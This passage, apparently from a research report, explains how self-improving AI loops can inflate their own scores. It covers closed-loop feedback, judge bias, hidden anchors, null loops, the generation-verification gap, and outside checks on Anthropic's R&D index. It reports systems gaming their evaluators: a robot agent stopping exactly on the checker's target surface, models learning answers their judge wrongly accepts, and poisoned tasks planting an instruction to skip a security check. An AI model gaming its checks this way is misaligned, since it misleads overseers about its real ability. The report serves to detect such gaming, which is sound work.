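A measurement can also be partly invariant. Suppose the old version's score equals its quality, while the new version's score is its quality plus 2. One more point of quality earns one more point of score in both, so the score still ranks each version's own outputs correctly. But when the two versions are equally good, the new one scores two points higher. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving language models tests designed for people, calls this weaker property *metric invariance*. It also describes a personality test that isn't invariant between people and language models, so the same score needn't mean the same thing for both.

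Comparing average scores requires less than the full condition. Chen, Zhu and Zheng assume only that the audit's error averages zero for every system the loop could select. That is still demanding, because a judge may treat all of today's versions alike and have a weakness that only a later version exploits.

### What a thermostat's records reveal

Control engineers have a similar problem when they try to learn how a process works from records made while a controller was running it. A thermostat increases the heat when the room gets cold, so its records may show the most heating when the room is coldest. Someone who mistook this correlation for cause and effect would conclude that the heater cools the room.

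Let u be the heat supplied, y the room's temperature relative to its setting, and v the effect of the weather. Each unit of heat raises the temperature by g:

y = g × u + v

The thermostat adds heat in proportion to how far the temperature has fallen:

u = −k × y

Negative values of u mean less heat than usual. The second equation can be rewritten as y = −u/k, so every recorded pair of u and y lies on a line with slope −1/k. Regressing y on u (fitting a line to the records) gives that slope whatever the value of g, so we can learn the thermostat's setting from the records but nothing about the heater.

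For example, if g = 2 and k = 0.5, the two equations give y = v/2 and u = −v/4. The fitted slope is therefore −2, although the heater's true effect is +2, and it would still be −2 if the heater were five times as powerful.

Now suppose somebody also turns the heat up or down at random. Call this outside disturbance r, so that u = r − k × y. Solving again gives

y = (g × r + v) / (1 + g × k)

u = (r − k × v) / (1 + g × k)

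The *covariance* of two quantities measures how much they vary together. Since r has nothing to do with the weather, v drops out of any covariance with r, and

cov(r, y) / cov(r, u) = g

In the example, y = r + v/2 and u = r/2 − v/4. If the disturbance r has a variance of 1, its covariances with y and u are 1 and 0.5. Their ratio is 2, which is the heater's true effect. This method works only because the disturbance influences the heater and is unrelated to the weather.

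Adding the disturbance is not enough if the analysis then ignores it. With R for the variance of r and V for the variance of v, the ordinary slope of y on u becomes

(g × R − k × V) / (R + k² × V)

In the example, this is 1.2 if R and V are equal, and 0 if V is four times R, in which case the heater appears to do nothing. More records don't correct the error. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that methods that ignore the feedback fail to recover the process, even from infinite data, if their model of the disturbances is wrong.

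*Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data* (Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues, 2008) describes a company that used a valve to control the flow of molten metal into a mould. The company wanted to know how the valve's position affected the metal's height, so it fitted models to records from normal operation. A controller designed from those models worked very badly. The models had mostly captured the negative inverse of the existing controller. In a second experiment, engineers added a test signal to the valve at a few frequencies. A model fitted only to the data at those frequencies came close to the one that theory predicted.

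Enqvist explains in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* that one standard method gives correct results about a process despite feedback if the data are informative enough and the model can describe both the process and its disturbances.

Even when the model has the right form, the data may not be informative enough. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, gives an example in which the present output depends on the last output through a number a and on the last input through a number b. The controller sets the input to −f times the output, so the records determine only the sum a + b × f. If f is 1 and the sum is 0.5, a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 fit the records as well as a = 0.4 and b = 0.1. Changing f to 2 during the experiment provides a second equation. If the new sum is 0.8, b must be 0.3 and a must be 0.2. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification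 of Processes in Closed Loop*, point out about a nearly identical example that knowing f without changing it is not enough to determine a and b.

A self-refining model can produce equally misleading records. Suppose it rewrites an answer more often when its judge gives a low score. Hard questions then get both low scores and many rewrites, so the most rewritten answers may be the worst even if every rewrite helps. Assigning some extra rewrites at random would reveal their effect. But the thermostat example assumes an accurate thermometer. If the judge's score is the only measure of the answers, random assignment shows how rewriting affects that score, which may differ from how it affects quality.

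### Four questions to ask about a measurement

Checking the condition directly requires knowing the quality of the outputs. But people usually know how they made a measurement, so they can look for arrows in the diagram that would break the condition. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's definition of an audit covers the first two questions below, and the other two are based on the diagram.

| Question | A case that passes | A case that fails |
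|---|---|---|
| Did anyone use the tasks to make a choice? | The second suite in *Athanor*, which the agents didn't know about | The 253 questions that helped decide when to stop training the self-rewarding Llama model |
| Does the grader share the judge's errors? | A program that compares answers with a hidden key | The grader that evolved with the mathematical prover and accounted for its entire lead |
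| Can the system alter or foresee the test? | SEAL's hidden games, when the agent learns only whether it passed | The tests that the Atari agents wrote for themselves |
| Does the result flow back into later choices? | The 30 separate games that measured the final Atari programs | SEAL's hidden games, which decide which program to keep |

SEAL's hidden games appear twice because a measurement can pass one question and fail another.

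The first question covers even small choices, such as which saved copy of a model to keep and which training settings to use. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 60% reported an evaluation on tasks that hadn't been used to make any such choice. A language model did much of the classification. In a random sample that a person also classified, with a third reader settling disagreements, the share was 45%.

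New tasks don't help with the second question if the old judge scores them the same way, because the audit then inherits all of the judge's bias (λ = 1).

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) suggests three ways to make a test harder to foresee: keeping the measure secret, randomising it, or choosing it after the work is finished. For example, academics who don't know which measures will decide their promotion have less reason to distort any one of them. They may also find it unfair not to know, and Manheim treats the loss of transparency as a real drawback.

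Knowing a test in advance does little harm when the only way to prepare for it is to get better at the work. A proof checker's rules can be public, because knowing them doesn't make an invalid proof pass. Manheim gives an example where knowing the rule does harm. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, so she bases part of the grade on the number of questions they ask. Asking questions had been a sign of learning, but students can now raise their grades with pointless questions, whether or not they are learning.

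The fourth question is about the future, so a measurement that passes now can fail later if a team changes its system after reading the result.

### The same problem in medicine, psychology and neuroscience

In medicine, *incorporation bias* arises when the result of a diagnostic test forms part of the diagnosis used to check it. Suppose a new blood test is no better than a coin toss. Doctors make the final diagnosis from a scan, but the scan is unclear for 30% of patients, and for those the doctors follow the blood test. The test then agrees with the diagnosis in all of the unclear cases and half of the others, so it appears to be 65% accurate. Doctors can avoid this bias by making the diagnosis without seeing the blood test result. Similarly, in Zhou's experiment, a model judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write its own answer before comparing.

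Personnel psychologists use the term *criterion contamination* when a measure of job performance reflects something other than performance. A company might check its hiring exam by comparing employees' exam scores with the ratings their supervisors later give them. If the supervisors have seen the exam scores, they may expect more from high scorers and rate them more generously. Suppose exam scores and performance vary equally and are unrelated, and each rating is the employee's performance plus half the exam score. Ratings and exam scores will then correlate at about 0.45, although the exam doesn't predict performance. Two employees who perform equally well will get different ratings if their exam scores differ, which violates conditional independence.

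Neuroscientists call their version *circular analysis*, or double dipping. A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes called voxels. Researchers might pick the voxels that respond most strongly to a task and then report how strongly they respond, using the same data. If 50,000 voxels contain only random noise, about 67 will exceed three standard deviations by chance, and their average will be about 3.3. In a second scan, those 67 voxels would average close to zero. Choosing and measuring with the same data also causes the false gain in the null loop. Researchers can avoid the error by using one part of the data to choose the voxels and another to measure the response.

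### Why internal scores can't confirm independence

The condition requires comparing outputs of equal quality, and internal scores don't show which outputs those are. Zhou's pass rate rose while accuracy stayed flat. Without the hidden anchor, this would have looked the same as a rise in both.

Gustavsson and colleagues prove a similar result about control. When a fixed, noise-free linear controller runs a process without any outside signal, several different processes can produce identical records, so an engineer generally can't tell from the records alone whether the estimated process is the true one. Whether the engineer can tell depends on prior knowledge of the process or on how the experiment was run.

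Comparing several internal scores is a useful check on what each one measures, but scores can also agree because they share an error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measures of one ability should share a signal that stands out from their separate errors, and should correlate more with one another than with measures of unrelated abilities. If a maths score correlates with a geography score as strongly as with another maths score, it may reflect something more general than mathematical ability.

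Psychologists who look for unfair test questions face the same difficulty. *Anchor Point Selection* explains that they first have to place the groups of test takers on a common scale, usually by choosing *anchor items* to link them. Suppose three sets of tasks are meant to measure the same ability, and a new version of a system beats the old one by 10 points on two of them and ties on the third. The scores alone can't show whether the new version is better and the third set is biased against it, or the versions are equal and the first two sets are biased in the new one's favour.

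*DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case in which nobody knows which items are fair. Any method for that case needs another assumption, such as that most items are fair. Such an assumption is risky when a model grades itself, because if the judge becomes more lenient, it may do so on every task at once.

Internal scores can show that a measurement is not independent. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, changing only the label on a selection changed the judge's score, which revealed the bias without an answer key. But a judge that passes this check may still favour its own style without recognising it as its own.

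Confirming independence therefore requires something from outside the loop. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest a program that checks the claimed property, a panel of experts whose agreement has been measured, or a fixed set of labelled cases. These can also be wrong, since the labels may contain mistakes and the experts may like the same tidy answers as the judge. Confidence in them has to come partly from knowing how they were made.

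### Does the measurer have to be another organisation?

A measurement made by an outside organisation can still depend on the system it measures. The organisation might use a public benchmark that the developer has already used to choose between versions, or another company's judge model that makes the same errors as the developer's.

A developer can also make an independent measurement of its own system. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who runs it. Guo and colleagues designed SEAL and ran the 30 games that measured its results, but they did not use those games to choose the programs.

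Outside organisations are most useful against biases introduced by people. Suppose a developer audits the same system ten times, each audit has a noise of 2 points, and the developer publishes only the best result. The published result will be about 3 points too high on average, even if every audit was independent of the system. An outside auditor has less reason to choose the most flattering result, but could still do so. Committing to publish all ten results would remove this bias, whoever ran the audits.

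## Which tests show whether a loop is open or closed?

Seven tests can show whether a loop is closed. The easiest requires only a description of the loop, and the most demanding requires rerunning the whole loop several times.

### Tests on paper

The first step is to list everything that goes into the score and every decision that depends on it. The loop looks closed if the score steers the system and the system can write, edit or predict anything that goes into the score. Both conditions are common. Of the 90 studies of self-improving systems that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 34 used the system's own judgement or a model judge as a development signal. In 14, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring criteria or tests, and eight of those reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

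The list can also reveal connections between graders that look separate. In a system called MASS, one of the two outside judges was the model that had written the practice tasks. The judges' grades improved, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

A description of a loop can show which side routes could exist, but it can miss some and doesn't show whether the system uses them. In the robotics study whose robot never completed its task, the loop accepted a change only after replays, paired trials in new scenes and a held-out task. Despite these seemingly strict checks, over 123 rounds the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface of the sphere that the checking program used to decide whether the robot had reached its target.

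If a panel of graders scores the work, the next test is to leave out the system's own grader and average the other scores. If the system's lead shrinks or disappears, as it did for the Red Queen Gödel Machine's mathematical prover, some or all of it came from that grader. The grader may still be right, since it may have detected something the others missed. A false lead can also survive the test if the remaining graders share that grader's errors. If the panel also supplied the reward, the grader has already influenced the system, and only a new run without it can remove that influence.

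### Tests on saved outputs

The third test is to plant outputs of known quality among those the judge scores. For example, a tester can change one digit in a correct solution, which makes it wrong but leaves it tidy, and rewrite another correct solution clumsily. If the judge accepts the tidy wrong answer and rejects the clumsy right one, a system can raise its score through style. With 200 planted wrong answers, the standard error of the judge's false-positive rate is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

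Zhou calculated a risk score before any training, as an early warning, by multiplying a model's false-positive rate (the share of its own wrong answers it accepts) by the share of its answers that are wrong. The risk score for the 4-billion-weight Qwen model was 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. A Llama model accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and training on its own verdicts inflated its score less.

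A judge that is strict at first can still accept most of the wrong answers that the system learns to write. Zhou tested three Qwen models, and the one with 8 billion weights was the strictest at first, accepting 44% of its own wrong answers. After training, the same frozen judge accepted 93%, the highest rate of the three. A test using only planted answers written before training would have missed this increase, so the test should also include known wrong answers from the trained system.

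The fourth test requires saved outputs from every round and a copy of every version of the judge, so that each judge can score each set of outputs. Apart from noise in the grading, the score for the same outputs can change only if the judge changes. Suppose the first judge accepts 60% of the original system's answers and 65% of the latest system's, while the latest judge accepts 75% and 80%. The logged score rises from 60% to 80%, but 15 of those 20 points come from the more lenient judge.

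The other 5 points may not be real either, because a system can learn to exploit a fixed judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that systems and evaluators can also adapt to each other while performance by independent criteria stagnates. It therefore recommends measuring the system's ability separately from the accuracy of its feedback, which requires some answers that neither the system nor the evaluator can influence.

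### Tracking the gap to a hidden anchor

One test uses a hidden anchor, a set of questions whose answer key is hidden from the system and the judge. In each round, the system answers the questions, the judge grades the answers, and a program compares them with the key. If the judge's pass rate rises but accuracy doesn't, the loop is closed.

Few studies make this comparison. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 39 of the 90 studies audited their systems across rounds or checkpoints, but only ten reported development and audit scores for the same rounds. One study that reported both followed a system called ECG-RSI for three rounds. Its error rate on the tasks that supplied its feedback fell from 39.6% to 21.3%, but its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when scores on three of the benchmarks fell.

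When the two scores come from different tasks, the cause of a widening gap is unclear. A coding agent called the Mendel Gödel Machine improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks used to develop it, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. It may have adapted to the quirks of the 60 tasks, or the other benchmarks may be harder to improve on. Scoring the same answers with both the judge and the answer key avoids this ambiguity.

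An anchor checks only what its key covers. If the key contains final answers, the system's explanations could get worse without anyone noticing.

### How large an anchor must be

An anchor with too few questions can't distinguish improvement from luck. At an accuracy of 20%, the standard error with 128 questions is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 128) = 0.035

or 3.5 points. Zhou used an anchor of this size to follow five rounds of training and found an average change of 2.4 points, plus or minus 3.5. That rules out a rise in accuracy as large as the rise in the judge's score, but not a small real gain. The larger test set behind Zhou's main result reduces the standard error to 1.1 points.

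To compare two versions on separate samples, the number of questions needed in each sample is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,100 questions in each sample. A rise to 30% takes about 290, and a rise to 22% about 6,500.

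Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces the number, because questions that are hard for both no longer add noise. Let D be the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and c the change in accuracy. Then

n = 7.85 × (D − c²) / c²

If the versions differ on 15% of the questions, detecting a 5-point change takes about 460 questions. If their answers are unrelated, it takes about 1,100, the same number as with separate samples.

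### Tests that rerun the loop

A null loop measures how much of the rise in scores comes from selection. One way to build it is to shuffle the scores among the candidates before the loop selects one. The loop still keeps the candidate with the highest score and logs that score, but the score is now unrelated to the candidate. If this log rises almost as much as the real one, the real log is weak evidence of improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found null controls of this general kind in 17 of the 90 studies.

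Shuffled scores still contain the real differences between candidates, so the highest of them may exceed what luck alone would produce. Using proposals that can't improve the result, such as rewording comments in a program, avoids this problem. With either method, the null loop doesn't measure how far a system can exploit its judge, because the system gets no feedback about which outputs the judge scores highly.

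For a system that learns by training, the equivalent test is to shuffle the rewards among its answers. The researchers should measure accuracy on the anchor in this run too, since some Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Such an improvement would be real, but it would not be due to the judge's assessments of the answers.

The most resource-intensive test is to cut the feedback. Researchers rerun the loop from the same starting system with the same resources, and record the score without letting it decide anything. For example, they can accept proposals at random, or train on an outside reward, as in the condition where Africa and Ting's models graded themselves but the grades didn't count. If the score rises only when it is used as feedback, while accuracy on the anchor is the same in both runs, the system has learned to raise the score by some means other than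 improving accuracy. If the score rises equally in both runs, something other than the feedback caused the rise.

The new run has to start from the original system, because a contaminated system can stay contaminated after the feedback changes. Pu, Gao and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another agent and its own method of improvement. Poisoned benchmark tasks led the system to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark.

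One rerun may not be enough. MedForge-RSI fixed its settings in advance and found that the best result from a single run often did not recur with different random seeds. Repeating a whole loop takes a lot of compute, and only 20 of the 90 studies audited two or more runs. Cutting the feedback also removes any real learning that the score produced, so the test has to compare accuracy as well as scores.

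### An invented example

Suppose a team runs an improvement loop for five rounds. In each round, the loop writes four proposals, a model judge grades them on 100 tasks, and the loop keeps the best version so far. The team also measures accuracy on a hidden anchor of 2,000 questions, and it runs a null loop many times with proposals that can't help. These figures are invented. The scores are percentages for the version kept after each round, and the null-loop score is an average over its runs. The last three columns split the rise in the internal score since the start into three parts, in percentage points.

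| Round | Internal score | Anchor accuracy | Null-loop score | Real gain | Selection | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 71 | 44 | 66 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 76 | 47 | 67 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 80 | 48 | 68 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 84 | 48 | 69 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 88 | 48 | 69 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

The real gain is the rise in anchor accuracy, and selection is the rise in the null-loop score. Judge bias is whatever remains:

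28 − 8 − 9 = 11

Only 8 of the 28 points the internal score gained are real improvement, and all 8 came in the first three rounds. The internal score then rose by another 8 points, 7 of them from judge bias. The judge was already too lenient before the loop began, when it accepted 60% of the answers and about 40% were right. That 20-point gap isn't part of the rise.

The real gain has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. If the anchor had 128 questions and each version answered a separate sample, the margin would be about 12 points, and the team couldn't tell whether the system had improved.

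The division between selection and judge bias is less certain. In the null loop, the final version is the luckiest of all 21 candidates. In the real loop, a late version can win because the judge is biased toward its style, so it may need less luck. The team can check by having the same judge grade the final version on fresh tasks. If the judge accepts 81% of those answers, selection accounts for 7 points (88 − 81) and judge bias for 13.

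### When an anchor stops being an anchor

The team might now release the version from round 3, because accuracy stopped rising there. This may be sensible, but it turns the anchor into a development signal. If the six versions in the table were equally good and their errors independent, choosing the one with the highest anchor accuracy would overstate its accuracy by about 1.4 points. If the anchor had only 128 questions, the overstatement would be about 5.6 points.

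Using a large anchor once to choose among six versions does it little damage. The damage grows if the team consults the anchor after every change, or reads the questions the system got wrong and rewrites its instructions to fix them. The system then reflects the anchor's contents, even though no one has shown it the anchor. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 14 of the 90 studies also used their evaluation tasks for selection, and that 11 reported the version that did best on the benchmark itself.

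A team that wants to use anchor results can split the questions into two sets before it starts. It can consult one set during development and use the other only once, after choosing the final version. If it then changes the system because of the result on the second set, it needs new questions for the next audit.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research is done by its own model, Claude. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a human in the loop). At AL4, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and none of the measured work reached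 AL5. To produce the index, Anthropic had its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records.

Claude therefore does the work and also judges who did it. Anthropic presents the index as information for the public, governments and outside researchers. If the index doesn't influence how Anthropic trains or chooses its models, the loop is still open. If Anthropic started to reward models for raising the index, the loop would close, because a model could raise it by writing records that exaggerate its own part in the work.

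The rating can be wrong even if the loop is open. If a newer version of Claude rated the August records, it might apply the scale differently, and rating both months' records with one model would reveal this. Anthropic could also plant records of projects in which it knows exactly what Claude did. Several people could independently rate a random sample of records to provide a reference for comparison. In a sample of 300 records, a share of 26% would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A change in the rater would have to be very large to explain the whole rise from under 1%, but it could easily account for a few percentage points.

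Anthropic acknowledges some of these problems, warning that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It also plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Ghaffary adds in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the evaluators' access to internal data would be comparable to that of employees.

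The closest outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, though it concerns a different quantity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing staff and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

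This supports the view that Claude contributes substantially to Anthropic's research, but it doesn't confirm the 26% figure. Research can speed up a lot even when AI only assists, and METR's interviews suggested that most of the progress still came from assistance. The benchmark data also came from Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the capability index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate real improvement.

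Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, but acknowledged that the redactions make them harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, which also promises Anthropic's own analysis.

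The assessment did make public some information that Anthropic's account had left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had publicly described the effect of AI on its research in August as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR used figures from the private version of the same report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

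### METR's developer trial

METR had earlier tested whether people can judge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, it randomly chose the tasks on which experienced software developers were allowed to use AI tools. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, but they took longer on the tasks where it was allowed.

Developers normally choose when to use AI, perhaps for easy tasks or when they are stuck, so their records can't show how much it helps. Random assignment solves this problem, as the random disturbance did in the thermostat example.

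The trial is useful here because it compared the developers' beliefs with an independent measurement of time that those beliefs couldn't influence, although it didn't study a system that improves itself. One measure indicated that AI had helped, and the other that it had hindered. In the online forum thread *wunan's Shortform*, a commenter cited the trial as a reason to doubt a model's system card, which reported that the median heavy user estimated a twofold speed-up.

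The result describes the tools of early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) announced new data on how AI accelerates software developers, but METR has remained sceptical of self-reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions, and METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

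The problem came up again in the November assessment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice the figure staff had given for an earlier model a few months before. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

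The 12 can't be compared directly with the measured 1.9, because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.8

times as fast. The staff's estimate could therefore be accurate for the tasks they had in mind and still be a poor guide to the company's progress. It could also be far too high, as the developers' beliefs were in 2025.

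A better test would compare the same AI researchers working with and without AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that such an experiment is hard to organise but that METR thinks it would be extremely informative.

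## When do self-scored systems really improve?

A system can use its own scores to improve if it recognises good work more reliably than it produces it. Many people who can't solve a crossword clue can still tell whether a suggested answer fits the clue and the grid. A model with this ability can write several answers, keep the ones it judges correct and train on them.

### The generation–verification gap

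Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability as the *generation–verification gap*, the amount by which a model's accuracy rises when it selects among its own answers by its own judgement. For a model that accepts or rejects each answer,

gap = accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers

Lu and colleagues calculated the benefit of a judge in the same way. Let p be the chance that an answer to a question is right, t the share of right answers that the model accepts, and f the share of wrong ones. The definition then becomes

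gap = p × (1 − p) × (t − f) / (share of all answers accepted)

The gap is zero if the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, however strict it is. It is also zero if the answers are all right or all wrong, because selection then makes no difference.

Suppose a model gets a question right in 60 of 100 attempts, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 73% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60% of all its answers. If training teaches the model to write answers like the accepted ones, its accuracy rises by about 13 points.

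If t and f never changed, repeating the process would take accuracy towards 100%. But the wrong answers that survive are the ones the model finds hardest to detect. As in the example of the three judges, suppose half of the original wrong answers are clumsy and half plausible, and the model accepts 10% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the plausible ones. That is still 50% overall. If training reproduces the mix of accepted answers exactly, the rounds go as follows:

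| Rounds of training | Accuracy | Share of answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 74.0% | 13.0 |
| 1 | 73.0% | 87.8% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 74.8% | 89.8% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 0.0 |

The internal score rises by 16 points and accuracy by 15, so almost all of the rise in score reflects real improvement. Improvement stops once nearly all the remaining errors are plausible enough that the model accepts them as often as right answers. The score could still rise if the wrong answers became even more plausible, but selection would no longer improve accuracy.

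### How large the gap is

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question. On maths problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. With a reliable judging method, larger models closed more of the distance between their accuracy and a perfect score.

The gap also depended on the task. On factual questions, the largest Qwen2 model was right 41% of the time, and selection changed this by less than 0.3 points. A model that can't answer a factual question correctly usually can't check an answer to it either. On small sudoku puzzles, selection raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. Checking a finished sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers, yet most of the models couldn't do it reliably enough to benefit.

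When four Qwen1.5 models trained repeatedly on answers they had selected, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The chance that at least one of many attempts was right also fell. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare right answers and settled on wrong ones. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, likewise found that benchmark scores could rise while answers became less varied and models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

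Two of the Qwen1.5 models improved by more than their gap in the first round because training also taught them to put the answer in the format the test required. That part of the gain was legitimate, but it didn't come from better maths.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found less evidence of a gap. They asked each model to pick the best of several answers it had written and compared its choice with a random pick. In 54 of 56 experiments, covering maths, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random one.

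The gap may not be zero, since the strongest models, including GPT-4-turbo, did slightly better than random on nearly every task. A model also has little to choose between when it has only a few answers and they are similar. In the researchers' illustration, three of the four answers are versions of "Utah". Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures may not apply to current ones. But Lu and colleagues later found that strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves.

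### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan and colleagues, made this kind of loop well known in 2024. They trained a Llama model on its own grades for two rounds and reported substantial gains, as did several later papers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, from January 2026, offers a mathematical explanation, but for a simpler loop in which the reward is the log-probability of the answer.

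The theory depends on how confident the model is in its favourite answer, meaning the complete answer it is most likely to write. Its *condition number* is

κ = the average over questions of 1 / (probability of the favourite answer)

A model that is certain of every answer has a κ of 1, but κ can be very large for long answers. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and κ is about 38,000.

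The first theorem concerns a single round of training on n examples. In the hardest cases, the share of questions on which the model fails is at least roughly

√(κ × log(number of possible models) / n)

An unsure model may therefore need very many examples. The second result is more encouraging because, over repeated rounds, the effect of the starting model shrinks exponentially and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

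These results require some assumptions:

- Training can reach the model that is best for the objective.
- The favourite answer always keeps at least some minimum probability.
- The favourite answer always stays ahead of the runner-up by some minimum margin.

Neither the assumptions nor the definition of failure is about whether the model's favourite answer is right. A model "fails" on a question if it gives its own favourite a probability of one half or less. In the earlier example of majority-vote training, the model became certain of a right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another, so by this definition it succeeded on both.

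The theory therefore explains how a self-rewarding loop can become stable even when the starting model is uncertain, but it doesn't show that the answers improve. They improve only if the answers the model favours are usually right to begin with, which is the same condition that makes sharpening useful.

### Training without judging the answers

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, studied a loop in which the model never judges whether its text is correct. They used two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, whose original training data are public. In each round, a model wrote a billion tokens of text and then trained on them.

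After three rounds, the smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how the researchers prompted it. The larger model's score fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. In a comparison run, training on a billion tokens from an existing corpus raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3. The training settings alone therefore don't explain the decline.

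The researchers also tried keeping only the text to which the smaller model assigned the highest probability, a criterion similar to the reward in the theory of self-rewarding. After one round, the score was 59.8, no better than at the start.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, the gains probably come from pipelines that people designed, which bring in outside knowledge through carefully written prompts, chosen tasks and filters. This fits Yuan and colleagues' loop, which started with thousands of human-written examples and a detailed grading prompt. But the OLMo-2 experiment didn't test such a pipeline. It didn't select right answers, so by Song and colleagues' formula the gap would be zero and we would expect no improvement. To measure how much the human-designed parts contribute, researchers would have to run a successful loop with and without each one.

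### Why self-play works in board games

A chess program can start with random moves, play against itself and learn to prefer the moves that lead to wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, starting from the rules alone. It produced all its own training games, but the rules determined who won, so its own assessment of a game couldn't change the result.

A game's result is a noisy guide to any single move, because the loser may have played some excellent ones, but the noise averages out over many games. The program can't exploit the result the way a writer can exploit a judge's taste for tidy answers, so the loop is open even though only the rules come from outside.

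A program's win rate against an identical copy stays at 50% however strong it becomes, so developers measure progress against saved earlier versions. Even that can mislead, because each new version could beat the last without any of them being better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses paper beats one who always chooses rock, and one who always chooses scissors beats the paper player but loses to the rock player.

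Language models can learn in a similar way when a proof checker or a set of fixed tests supplies the result. Chen and colleagues report that almost all new systems in which models revise their own answers now base their criticism on something external, such as running the code or looking up a source, and that studies of unaided self-correction have become rare.

Some systems called self-play lack this advantage. If two copies of a model debate and a third picks the winner, no rule determines the result, and either debater can win by learning what persuades the third copy.

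### What 90 studies of self-improvement tested

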